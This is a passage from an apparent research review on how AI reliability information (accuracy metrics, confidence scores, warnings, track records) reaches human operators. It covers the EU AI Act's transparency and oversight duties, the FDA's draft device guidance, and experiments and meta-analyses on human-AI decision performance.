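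The European Commission's text of *Article 15* repeats that the instructions must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum and doesn't prescribe a metric. The choice of metric matters to a buyer whose cases differ from the provider's. Suppose two fracture AIs both have a declared accuracy of 89%, measured where 30% of scans show a fracture. If one misses more fractures and the other raises more false alarms, their accuracy could differ at a hospital where fractures are rarer.

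| | First AI | Second AI |
|---|---|---|
| Declared accuracy | 89% | 89% |
| Hit rate | 80% | 65% |
| Correct rejection rate | 93% | 99% |
| Positive predictive value at a clinic where 3% of scans show a fracture | 26% | 67% |

A clinic that knows only the declared accuracy can't tell whether most alerts will be false. If the instructions also give the hit and correct rejection rates, the clinic can estimate the predictive value using its own base rate. The declared figure also depends on what the provider counts as a correct answer, as the audits of Epic's sepsis model showed.

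The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires the provider to supply a system in a way that enables the people who oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its capacities and limitations, detect anomalies and unexpected performance, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine automatically or too much.

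Awareness of automation bias doesn't help an operator tell which of an AI's answers are wrong. A doctor given only a general warning about over-reliance could start rejecting good advice, as people did in the second experiment by Li and colleagues.

Providers can meet Article 14 through features built into the system, measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The appliedAI Institute's *Human Oversight* gives dashboard warnings as an example of how overseers could monitor a system, and lists instructions for use among the ways to inform them. The Act therefore allows live warnings but does not explicitly require them. It is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for uses such as policing and border control.

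According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the hospital itself must use the system as instructed, keep its automatic logs, and make sure that any input data the hospital controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended use. *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that the hospital must also make sure overseers have the competence, training, authority and support they need. What a doctor learns about the AI's limits will therefore depend largely on how the hospital trains its staff.

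### When the EU duties apply

None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. Most of them were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the supporting technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The regulation left the wording of Articles 13 to 15 unchanged.

| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
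|---|---|
| Listed purposes, such as assessing loan applicants | From 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by then | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems already on the market and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The exemption for existing systems covers a whole product line. If a provider sells the first copy of a fracture AI in June 2028, it can keep selling that model to private clinics without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Doctors who use the oldest products may therefore be the most likely to lack the required information.

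The amendments could also narrow the duties for medical devices. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where other product laws already give equal or better protection. It may then limit the corresponding parts of the Act, including Articles 13 to 15, as long as this does not reduce the overall level of protection.

Technical standards could make the Act's general wording more precise, and a provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the rules it covers. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. A standard on logging, transparency and human oversight was still in development when AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, published practical recommendations on oversight.

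A weaker duty, already in force, requires organisations that provide or use AI to take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy". The original Act required them to ensure a sufficient level of literacy as far as they could, but since July 2026 they don't have to guarantee any particular level.

### The FDA's guidance on medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including AI that reads scans. Its most detailed advice on what manufacturers should disclose about AI is a January 2025 draft marked nonbinding and "not for implementation". The draft defines transparency as making important information accessible and "functionally comprehensible". By that definition, giving doctors a figure in a manual isn't enough if they can't understand the manual.

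*FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a summary by the law firm King & Spalding, lists what the FDA wants in a device's labelling (which includes its instructions), including the data used to develop the model, performance data and metrics, performance monitoring, and all known limitations. The text should suit the intended user's reading level. The FDA also recommends including a model card and provides an example.

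The FDA also asks manufacturers to describe any settings that users can change, such as alert thresholds, and how users can tell which setting is active. If a device has several preset thresholds, the application for authorisation should give the range of performance at each. Changing the threshold makes the old percentages wrong, just as a software update can, and a doctor who doesn't know about the change would be relying on them.

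On distribution shift, the FDA warns that the systems supplying an AI's inputs can change over time in ways that affect performance but "may not be evident to users". 24x7's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance for AI-Enabled Devices* reports that the agency's draft covers how and when manufacturers should describe their plans to monitor performance after release. The FDA learns from such a plan how the manufacturer intends to notice a problem, but a doctor would need the result of that monitoring, such as a message that accuracy has fallen since the hospital replaced its scanner.

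A manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a plan for future software changes in advance, and can then make those changes without a new application. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that such a plan includes labelling or certain notification requirements. These requirements could help with outdated track records, provided the notice reaches doctors and gives the new version's predictive values as well as its overall accuracy.

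The FDA may soon finalize its draft guidance on disclosure and monitoring. An earlier agenda put this work on the lower-priority "B-list", but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that it is now among the agency's top priorities for the 12 months from October 2026. The FDA also plans to draft guidance on generative AI, which produces text or images. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate devices that use generative AI before release and monitor them afterwards.

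### What manufacturers publish

The FDA had authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices by January 2025, and it publishes a summary of the evidence for many of them. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) examined 130 devices authorised between 2015 and 2020. Only 17 summaries mentioned that evaluators had considered performance in different demographic groups. For 93 devices, the public documents reported no testing at more than one site. Even a test at several sites may produce only one combined figure, which can hide poor performance at a particular site.

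These gaps seem to have persisted. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) covered a larger set of 692 devices authorised up to 2023. Only 3.6% of the devices' summaries reported the race or ethnicity of study participants, and 81.6% did not give their ages. Fewer than half contained detailed performance results. If a summary for the fracture AI omitted patients' ages, a hospital couldn't tell from it whether the test had included children.

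These counts cover only public summaries, so a hospital may find more in the labelling that comes with a device. But a hospital that is still choosing between products often has little else to compare. Both counts predate the FDA's 2025 draft, so they can't show whether manufacturers have since followed its advice.

### The rules and the operator's needs

The Act and the FDA's draft deal best with facts that the supplier can write down before the sale.

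| What the operator needs | EU AI Act | FDA's draft guidance | How it reaches the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | Provider must declare accuracy and metrics | Labelling should give performance data and metrics | In a document |
| Predictive value at the local base rate | No explicit duty | Depends on which metrics the manufacturer gives | Only if the hospital calculates it |
| Known limits | Circumstances that affect accuracy, and groups "when appropriate" | All known limitations | In a document |
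| Notice of a shift | Overseers must be able to detect anomalies | A description of performance monitoring | Live only if someone builds a warning |

No supplier could print the local predictive value in a manual for all its customers, because the base rate differs between hospitals. The logs that the Act requires hospitals to keep don't record whether the AI was right, but a hospital that adds the confirmed diagnoses can calculate its own predictive values and update them as its patients change.

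Known limits would be easier to show when a doctor is making a decision. Hospital records already include the patient's age, so the software could display "less accurate on children" only beside children's scans. The Act doesn't explicitly require this, and the FDA's draft can't, because it isn't binding. A provider can comply with Article 13 by putting the same warning in the instructions, but then a doctor has to read it beforehand and remember it when looking at a child's scan.

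A document can only prepare operators for shifts in the data by describing the patients and scanners in the original test, so that an attentive doctor could recognise an unfamiliar case. A case flag or a drift alarm can alert the doctor that this month's patients are different, which a document can't do, but the Act doesn't specify how to detect anomalies.

### Whether operators read the documents

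Little research appears to exist on whether doctors or loan officers open the instructions for the AI they use. The nearest evidence is about people choosing a model. Liang and colleagues added detailed model cards to 42 popular models that had sparse ones or none, and found that the additions were moderately associated with more weekly downloads. This suggests some developers notice documentation when they select a model, but a download doesn't show that anyone used the limitations section to judge a particular answer.

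Reading a document may not be enough either. In the study by Mozannar and colleagues, every participant read a card listing the AI's accuracy in different circumstances, but those who also took short lessons did better on the traffic-light images than those who didn't. Because everyone saw the card, the study can't show whether it had any effect.

Much of a warning's benefit can be lost when people don't read the document that contains it. In the fracture example, doctors who know about the AI's problem with children are four points more accurate than if they always followed the AI. If a hospital relies on the instructions to inform its doctors, and only a quarter of them have read and remember the warning, the average gain is one point.

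## Presenting several reliability signals together

Suppose the hospital does put the warning about children on the screen. A doctor opens a child's X-ray and sees that the AI reports a fracture with 95% confidence, and that it has been right on 65% of children's scans. The doctor is right on 85% of scans, so the AI's confidence is a reason to follow it, but its record is a reason to overrule it.

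### What two conflicting figures imply

The doctor needs to know how often the AI was right on children's scans with a high score, and the hospital can work this out from its record. The midpoint of the two figures, 80%, is not a reliable estimate, because each figure is an average over a different group of past scans. The 95% comes from all the scans with a high score, most of which are adults'. The 65% comes from all the children's scans, most of which had lower scores.

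In the fracture AI's test, 600 scans had a score of 90% or more, and 40 of them were children's. Suppose the AI was right on 28 of those 40.

| | Score of 90% or more | Score below 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 542 of 560 (97%) | 218 of 240 (91%) | 760 of 800 (95%) |
| Children | 28 of 40 (70%) | 102 of 160 (64%) | 130 of 200 (65%) |
| All | 570 of 600 (95%) | 320 of 400 (80%) | 890 of 1,000 (89%) |

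The figure for this scan is therefore 70%, which can't be worked out from the 95% and the 65%. The totals in the table would be the same if the AI had been right on any number of the 40 scans from 10 to 40, so its accuracy on such scans could be anything from 25% to 100%.

The doctor's decision depends on which accuracy figure applies. If the doctor's errors are independent of the AI's, an AI with 70% accuracy is right in only 29% of disagreements, so the doctor should overrule it. An AI that gets 38 of 40 cases right would be right in 77% of disagreements, so the doctor should accept its answer.

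A hospital that has only the separate figures can make a rough estimate using odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones:

odds given both signals = (odds given the score × odds given the kind of case) / overall odds

For the child's scan this is 19 × 1.86 / 8.09 = 4.4, which corresponds to 81%. The formula assumes that a patient's age is unrelated to the score, both among the AI's right answers and among its wrong ones. Here they are related, because children's scans tend to get low scores, so the formula counts the same difficulty twice. For a child's scan with a low score, it gives 48%, while the true figure in the table is 64%.

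The joint record has only 40 cases, so the plausible range is wide, from 55% to 82%. But the whole range is below the doctor's 85%, so 40 cases are enough for this decision.

### How people weigh the figures

Most operators don't see a joint figure, so they have to weigh the separate ones themselves. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) tested how people do this, using 1,224 online participants and the speed-dating task that Yin and colleagues had used. The model's stated accuracy was 60% or 90%. Its confidence scores were all low (50% to 80%) or all high (80% to 100%). After judging 20 dates, participants learned that the model had been right on 55% or 95% of them, and then judged 20 more.

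Before this feedback, higher confidence mainly changed what people said they believed. Among participants with the less accurate model, it raised their estimate of the chance that an answer was correct by 7.2 points, while a higher stated accuracy raised it by 2.7 points. The higher stated accuracy also made them switch to the model's answer in 5.5% more of the cases where they had first disagreed. The effect of confidence on switching was too uncertain to rely on.

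The next table shows the effects after the feedback, in standard deviations.

| What was higher | Belief that the answer was correct | Agreement with the model | Switching to its answer | Self-reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.56 | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Stated accuracy | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.10 (uncertain) |
| Observed accuracy | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

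Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as only an estimate. The effect of the model's confidence on belief may be partly an artefact, since participants saw that confidence as a number between 0 and 1 and then gave their own belief on the same scale.

The researchers worry that people relied too much on a record of only 20 dates. The concern is partly justified, but 20 dates were enough to tell these two models apart. A model that gets 11 right plausibly has a true accuracy between 34% and 74%, and one that gets 19 right between 76% and 99%. Ignoring the confidence level also didn't hurt participants' results in the second half, when every model gave the same answers and was right on 16 of the 20 dates. And because each participant saw only high confidence scores or only low ones, the experiment can't show whether people would have distinguished a model's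 more confident answers from its less confident ones.

Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, did mix high and low scores. Their 112 participants predicted whether a person earned more than $100,000 a year. One group saw only the model's prediction, and a second also saw its confidence. A third saw both, along with the information that the model was right 91% of the time when it predicted a lower income and 59% of the time when it predicted a higher one. The paper calls these figures "recall" (the hit rate), but as worded on the screen they are predictive values.

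Participants who saw confidence alone rated their reliance on the model 9.8% higher, and their trust 6.3% higher, when its confidence was high. In the group that also saw the predictive values, high confidence did not raise either rating. In a fourth group, which saw explanations as well, high confidence raised trust but not reliance.

The predictive values also seemed to affect which answers people accepted. The figures below cover cases where the participant was unsure, the model was confident, and the two disagreed.

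| Model's prediction | Switched after seeing confidence | Switched after seeing confidence and predictive values |
|---|---|---|
| Lower income (right 91% of the time) | 60% | 89% |
| Higher income (right 59% of the time) | 57% | 41% |

These differences weren't statistically significant, and the extra figures didn't improve final accuracy. Participants may have had good reason to doubt the confident predictions of a high income, but they couldn't tell from the display whether they did. Marking down a 90% score because of the 59% is correct if the model is overconfident about high incomes, but a mistake if its scores for such predictions are calibrated, because the 59% is then just the average of the high scores and the low ones. As a step towards resolving this, Papantonis and Belle propose grouping similar cases and reporting the model's record for each group.

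### Numbers, words and colours

A joint record can appear as "70%" or as "right on 28 of 40 similar scans". *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) describes the evidence that such counts, known as natural frequencies, work better than percentages as inconclusive. But the count lets the doctor see that the record contains only 40 scans.

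Markus and colleagues compared decimals with traffic lights as ways to show an AI's reliability. They asked 104 people to choose replies to ten customer emails from eight templates, which an AI had ranked. For two of the emails, the AI ranked the right reply second.

| Scores of the top two replies | Traffic lights | Correct with decimals | Correct with traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 96% | 84% |
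| 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow and yellow | 66% | 88% |

A plausible explanation is that colours hide differences within a category and exaggerate differences between categories. On the first email, a red light discouraged people from choosing the right reply. On the second, two yellow lights gave no reason to prefer either reply, while the decimals favoured the wrong one. The groups also differed on a third email for reasons the researchers couldn't explain, so some of the difference between groups may be due to the particular emails.

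A display can also combine a number with a colour. Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023), in *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, asked 201 people to identify plants and animals in photographs using an AI's ranked list of labels. Participants who also saw a percentage and a coloured bar beside each label were right 57% of the time, compared with 52% for the others, and were not significantly more confident. Always choosing the AI's first label would have been right 59% of the time. The percentage and bar appeared together, so the study can't show which helped.

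Graded alarms replace an on-off signal with several levels, such as "OK", "potentially too high" and "too high". *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) cites experiments by Wiczorek and Manzey in which such alarms led to better decisions than two-level ones. It also cites experiments by Bartlett and McCarley in which people used an aid to judge the main colour of dot patterns. Showing how certain the aid was in graded form didn't help, whether as a rating, a ratio such as 39:1 or a percentage.

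Tatasciore and colleagues tested confidence labels in words. In their experiment, 131 students chose uncrewed vehicles for 200 simulated missions, with advice from a system that was right 75% of the time. About half of them also saw whether the system was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. The labels had no overall effect on accuracy, decision time, workload or trust. Participants did respond to them, though, rejecting more of both the wrong and the right advice on "somewhat confident" missions.

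Pilots in an earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter did much the same with an aid that detected ice on the aircraft. Many said they always disagreed with it when its confidence was low, even though it was sometimes right. People have to guess the probability behind a label such as "somewhat confident". If such advice is right 60% of the time, an operator who takes the label to mean "probably wrong" will do worse than one who sees the number, unless the operator is right more than 60% of the time without the aid.

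Language models often express doubt in the first person, as in "I am not sure". Readers took notice of such phrases in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, but the phrases sound like the model's opinion of itself. A developer reporting an externally measured track record should therefore word it differently, for example "this system was right on 28 of 40 similar questions", so that readers don't confuse the two.

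The experiment by Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson on identifying soldiers suggests putting the reliability figure next to the answer it describes. For the fracture AI, this would mean printing "right on 28 of 40 similar scans" beside the alert rather than in a separate panel of statistics.

### General warnings and when to give them

The easiest message to give is a general reminder that the AI can be wrong. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested such messages in three experiments. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample contained more dark cells or more light ones. An AI advised them on 60 samples and was wrong on 10, all of which had the same proportion of dark cells. Participants then judged 25 more samples without the AI.

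They read the message once, before starting. In the first experiment, the message gave the AI's accuracy as either "20% wrong" or "80% correct". In the other two, it was a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The table shows how often participants misjudged the kind of sample on which the AI failed. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.

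| Experiment | Message | Errors with the AI | Errors after it was switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | None | 29% | 19% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (198 people) | None | 30% | 28% |
| | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 (243 people) | None | 35% | 24% |
| | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| | General warning, but no AI | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to emphasise an AI's errors than its accuracy, but their data support this only weakly. The "20% wrong" group made significantly fewer errors than the uninformed group, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples. It didn't differ significantly from the group given the accuracy wording.

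The general warning reduced errors in the second experiment. The third experiment repeated the second with an extra group, and this time the warning made no significant difference while the AI was giving advice. It may have had some effect after the advice stopped. People who had not been warned still made more errors than people who had never used the AI, while those who had been warned did not differ significantly from people who had never used it.

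The last row of the table shows how little the warning achieved in the third experiment. People could judge these samples almost perfectly by themselves, yet with the AI's advice and a warning they got about a third of them wrong. In the first experiment, the uninformed participants estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than either other group's estimate, yet they followed its bad advice most often, so ignorance of its average accuracy wasn't the cause. They would probably have gained more from knowing which samples the AI got wrong.

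The timing of the message may also have limited its effect. In the third experiment, errors rose from the first half of the AI-assisted samples to the second, even among people who had read the warning. The warning's effect could have faded, or people could have grown used to an AI that was right on most samples. Repeating the message on every sample might have kept people alert, but an identical message wouldn't help them tell good answers from bad ones. Labels like those in the experiments on outlier warnings avoid this problem because they appear at the moment of decision and differ between cases.

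### The operator's own accuracy

All of these signals concern the AI, but the decision rule compares the AI's chance of being right with the operator's. In the experiment by Papantonis and Belle, people's confidence in their own answer affected their reliance on the model about three times as much as the model's confidence did. People who misjudge their own accuracy can still make a bad decision, even when the AI's reliability is displayed perfectly.

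In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) ran three studies in which people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. In the first, 94 people stated how sure they were, saw an AI's advice and made a final choice. Those with worse-calibrated self-confidence followed more wrong advice and rejected more right advice. The correlations were moderate (0.34 and 0.40), and they don't show that poor calibration caused the errors, because someone who is bad at the task is likely to be both overconfident and often wrong.

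The second study left out the AI and compared three ways to improve people's self-confidence:

- One group had to give reasons why their answer might be wrong.
- Another bet coins on each answer.
- A third practised on 20 cases, learning after each one whether they had been right, overconfident or underconfident, and then saw a chart of their confidence against their accuracy.

Giving reasons and practising with feedback improved calibration, while betting didn't. Participants who received no help had the worst calibration but were more satisfied with their own confidence than either group that improved. So we can't expect people to notice their own poor calibration.

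In the third study, 117 people worked with an AI that was right 75% of the time and displayed its confidence. About half of them first did the practice with feedback. When these participants disagreed with the AI, they were more likely than the others to go with whichever answer was held with more confidence, their own or the AI's. On a yes-or-no question that is the best policy, provided the person and the AI are both calibrated and their errors are independent.

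The practice reduced under-reliance but not over-reliance. People made fewer errors when the AI was confident and right or unsure and wrong, but more errors when its confidence was misleading. This happens even with a well-calibrated AI. In the researchers' set of 20 cases, the AI was right on 9 of the 10 with high confidence scores and 6 of the 10 with low scores. Its confidence was therefore misleading on 7 cases, 6 of which were correct answers with low scores. A person who is 70% sure of their own answer and rejects advice that has a 60% chance of being right has decided sensibly, but will often turn down a correct answer.

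Participants who practiced had higher final accuracy than the comparison group, and they exceeded the AI's 75%. But they were already right 78% of the time before they saw any advice, and the advice didn't significantly improve on that. The 20 practice cases probably taught them about incomes as well as about themselves. The comparison group had no such practice, so the study can't separate the two effects.

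A display could show the operator's record next to the AI's. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) tested this with people choosing meals for someone with diabetes. Accuracy may have improved slightly (p = 0.092), but only 18 people used that display, so the result is weak evidence. For the child's X-ray, the display would show that the AI was right on 70% of similar scans and this doctor on 85% of children's scans.

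### What each extra signal costs

The measured costs in time and effort are mostly small, and they depend on what the operator has to do with the signal.

| Addition | Measured effect on time or effort |
|---|---|
| "Somewhat" or "highly" confident (Tatasciore and colleagues) | No overall difference, but slower decisions and a higher workload when the label was "somewhat" |
| Percentages and coloured bars (Vasudevanallur Subramanian and colleagues) | None: 10 seconds per image with or without them |
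| Traffic lights instead of decimals (Markus and colleagues) | Workload of 32 against 27 out of 100, not a significant difference |
| Reasons why one's own answer might be wrong (Ma and colleagues) | Higher mental demand |
| Practice with feedback (Ma and colleagues) | 20 extra cases beforehand, with no rise in mental demand |

Slower decisions on doubtful cases aren't necessarily a drawback, since those cases deserve more time. However, these experiments were short and didn't measure how many warnings people ignore after months of use.

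Separate warnings add up quickly. Suppose the hospital's display warns the doctor about every child, every score below 90% and every unusual scan, and that the case flag for unusual scans goes off on 13.5% of scans regardless of age or score. Out of 1,000 scans, 440 are children's or have a low score, and the case flag goes off on about 76 of the rest. Over half of all scans therefore carry at least one warning, yet the AI is right on about 82% of those scans. A doctor could easily stop reading the warnings, including the one about children, which is the most useful.

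Before adding a signal, the hospital can check whether it would ever change the best decision. Given the record in the first table, a doctor who reads 85% of each kind of scan correctly should follow the AI on adults and overrule it on children, whatever its confidence score. Once the display shows the AI's record on children, adding the score would not improve this doctor's decisions.

If the AI had been right on 38 of the 40 high-scoring children's scans, the score would be worth showing for children, but following the AI on those 40 would add only four correct answers per 1,000 scans. The score is more useful to a doctor whose own certainty varies. A doctor who is only 67% sure about a child's scan should follow the AI if its score is high, because it is then right 70% of the time, and overrule it if the score is low.

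## Whether reliability information improves joint decisions

A hospital can calculate whether a signal should change a doctor's decisions, but the doctor may not use the signal as calculated. For it to make final decisions more accurate, five things all have to be true:

- The signal is informative. A confidence score that is equally high for right and wrong answers can't help anyone.
- It adds to what the operator already knows. In the income study by Zhang and colleagues, workers already agreed with most of the model's high-confidence predictions.
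- The operator understands it. In the drone experiment by Du and colleagues, participants who saw hit and correct rejection rates kept making checks that weren't worth their time.
- The operator acts on it. People can doubt a piece of advice and follow it anyway.
- The operator has a better answer to fall back on. Readers in the study by Steyvers and colleagues noticed a language model's doubts but knew too little to choose better answers themselves.

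Doctors don't always act on their doubts about advice. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) asked 138 radiologists and 127 other physicians to diagnose eight chest X-rays each, with advice that was wrong for two of them. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers attributed some of it to an AI. Physicians often relied on the wrong advice even though they felt less confident about it. Radiologists rated advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but the label made no significant difference to their diagnoses.

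About 28% of the radiologists misdiagnosed both X-rays that came with wrong advice, and another 28% got both right. Gaube and colleagues call the first group susceptible, but two X-rays are too few to identify susceptible doctors. If every radiologist had an even chance of diagnosing each of these X-rays correctly, 25% would get both wrong and 25% would get both right.

Partial failures at several of these points can shrink a real benefit until it is hard to detect. Telling doctors about the fracture AI's problem with children could raise accuracy from 89% to 93%. If 80% of doctors understand the warning and 75% of those act on it, the average gain falls from 4 points to 2.4. If doctors are also right on only 70% of children's scans instead of 85%, it falls to 0.6 points. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain, an experiment needs about 800 independent decisions per group if the gain is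 4 points and about 42,000 if it is 0.6 points.

### The average result across 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment had to report how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. Many had several conditions or outcomes, so there were 370 comparisons.

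The researchers measured complementary performance, which they call synergy, with a statistic called Hedges' g. Apart from a small correction for sample size, it is

g = (team's average score − average score of the better of human and AI) / standard deviation.

The standard deviation reflects how much scores vary between participants. If it is 10 percentage points, a g of −0.2 means the team was 2 points less accurate than the better of the human alone and the AI alone.

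| Comparison | g | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – where people were better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| – where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| – where people saw the AI's confidence | −0.12 | −0.31 to 0.07 |
| – where they didn't | −0.29 | −0.50 to −0.08 |

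On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the human-AI team did worse than the better of the two alone. The benefit to people may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers found signs that studies showing such a benefit were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for the comparison between the team and the better of the two.

Human-AI teams lost less performance when people saw the AI's confidence, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to emphasize confidence displays less. The evidence for this is limited because the analysis recorded only whether people saw a confidence score, not how well the score separated right answers from wrong ones. Experiments with and without scores also differed in their tasks, participants and AIs, and the uncertainty ranges are wide enough to include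 a useful benefit.

Whether people or the AI did better alone made a much larger difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than an AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust its answers. They cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues. People were worse than the AI at spotting fake reviews (55% accuracy against 73%) and reached 69% with its help. They were better than the AI at classifying birds (81% against 73%) and reached 90% with its help.

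However, the same pattern can appear when people judge advice equally well in both situations. Suppose a doctor is right on 85% of scans and makes errors independently of the AI's. When the two disagree, the doctor accepts the AI's advice 60% of the time if it is right and 10% of the time if it is wrong. With an AI that is right on 70% of scans, the team is right on 89%, which is better than either alone. With an AI that is right on 95%, the team is right on 93%, which is worse than the AI alone.

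The meta-analysis can't show whether track records, known limits or shift flags help. The researchers coded 11 features of each experiment, including the type of task and whether people saw explanations or confidence scores, but none of these three signals. Cabrera and colleagues varied warnings about groups on which the AI performs poorly, but too few other experiments varied anything similar to support a comparison.

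### Feedback and learning

Most of these experiments gave participants little chance to learn when to rely on the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, recoded all 74 papers and found that the typical study had a single session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 papers included a feedback condition.

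Without feedback, g was −0.17 (range −0.37 to 0.00), and with feedback it was 0.12 (range −0.28 to 0.34). This is only weak evidence that feedback matters, since the data are about 2.4 times as likely if it does as if it doesn't.

The difference was clearer where the AI also explained its answers. In those comparisons, g was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Berger and colleagues argue that explanations help mainly when people can check the AI's reliability against outcomes. But only 24 of the 370 comparisons had both explanations and feedback. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. None of the papers compared the same task with and without feedback, so something else about those studies could explain the result.

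The reanalysis still weakens the case that people can't learn to use reliability information. In the coloured-dot experiment in *Beyond Accuracy*, for example, people who got feedback made good use of informative confidence scores. Berger and colleagues also examined three studies with published data on individual decisions and found that participants learned to follow a better-performing AI over time only when they had informative signals.

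Many operators also get little feedback at work, so the experiments without feedback may be more realistic for their jobs. A displayed track record could replace some of the experience these operators lack, but none of the 74 papers varied feedback, so they can't show how well it would replace that experience.

### Measuring the gain that was possible

If an experiment finds no improvement, the signal may have been useless, or people may have used it badly. Guo and colleagues provide a way to separate these explanations by comparing four figures:

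- The baseline is the accuracy from always following the human or always following the AI, whichever is better.
- The benchmark is the accuracy of an ideal decision-maker who uses all the available information to choose between the human's answer and the AI's in each case.
- The constrained benchmark is the best accuracy possible for someone who accepts the AI's answer in the same share of disagreements as the participants did.
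- The last figure is the participants' actual accuracy.

The benchmark minus the baseline is the attainable gain. The benchmark minus the constrained benchmark is the loss from accepting the AI's answers too often or too rarely. The constrained benchmark minus the actual accuracy is the loss from accepting them in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the attainable gain to compare different experiments.

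In the fracture example, the baseline is 89%. If the patient's age is the only clue to the AI's reliability, the benchmark is 93%, so the attainable gain is 4 percentage points. If the errors are independent within each age group, the doctor and the AI disagree on 148 adults and 79 children per 1,000 scans. The ideal doctor accepts the AI's answer for all 148 adults and none of the 79 children. The table compares this doctor with two invented groups who have read the same warning.

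| Doctors | Accept AI on adults | Accept AI on children | Accuracy | Loss from accepting too often or too rarely | Loss from the wrong cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 100% | 0% | 93.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Too cautious | 50% | 0% | 89.0% | 4.0 points | 0 |
| Ignore the warning | 65% | 65% | 87.6% | 0 | 5.4 points |

The cautious doctors understood the warning and only need to accept more of the AI's advice on adults. The doctors who ignore the warning accept the AI's answer exactly as often as the ideal doctor, but for the wrong patients. A simple comparison with the AI alone would miss this difference and suggest that the warning was useless, because neither group does better than the AI.

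If the AI had instead been right on 89% of adults and 89% of children, the benchmark would also have been 89%. The signal would then have produced a null result however well doctors used it. The income study by Zhang and colleagues was close to this situation, because the model was more accurate than the workers at every level of confidence.

The ideal decision-maker in this framework already knows how often the AI is right on each kind of case, so showing a track record wouldn't change the benchmark. To measure the value of a track record, researchers would need a second benchmark for an ideal decision-maker who hasn't seen it.

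Guo and colleagues applied their method to three earlier experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that the benchmark was barely above the baseline. The experiment could therefore hardly have found complementary performance, whatever the display showed. Even so, participants who saw the AI's overall accuracy did better than those who saw heatmaps explaining its predictions, mainly because they were better at choosing which advice to accept. This is surprising because the accuracy figure was the same for every review. Perhaps people who knew the AI was accurate kept their own answer only when they felt sure of it.

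In another experiment, Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from a law-school admission test with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The teams did better than either the people or the AI alone, but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had caused over-reliance. According to the reanalysis, accepting too much advice reduced performance very little, and most of the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions.

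An estimate of the attainable gain can be too high. When every case is unique, as with the text of a review, a benchmark fitted to the results can match each case to the answer that turned out to be right. In the fracture example this would give 98%, which no doctor could reach by knowing the patient's age. Guo and colleagues used this generous benchmark for their main results, then confirmed their conclusions with a stricter one that groups similar cases.

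### Routing cases instead of informing people

If people use reliability information badly, an organisation can instead use it in a router, a program that lets the AI decide some cases and sends the rest to a person. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an image-sorting experiment by Hemmer and colleagues in which the AI kept the images on which it expected to be more confident than a person. People alone were right 67% of the time, the AI alone 75% and the combination 84%. However, only three of the 106 experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis divided the work in advance, so it provides little evidence of how well this works in general.

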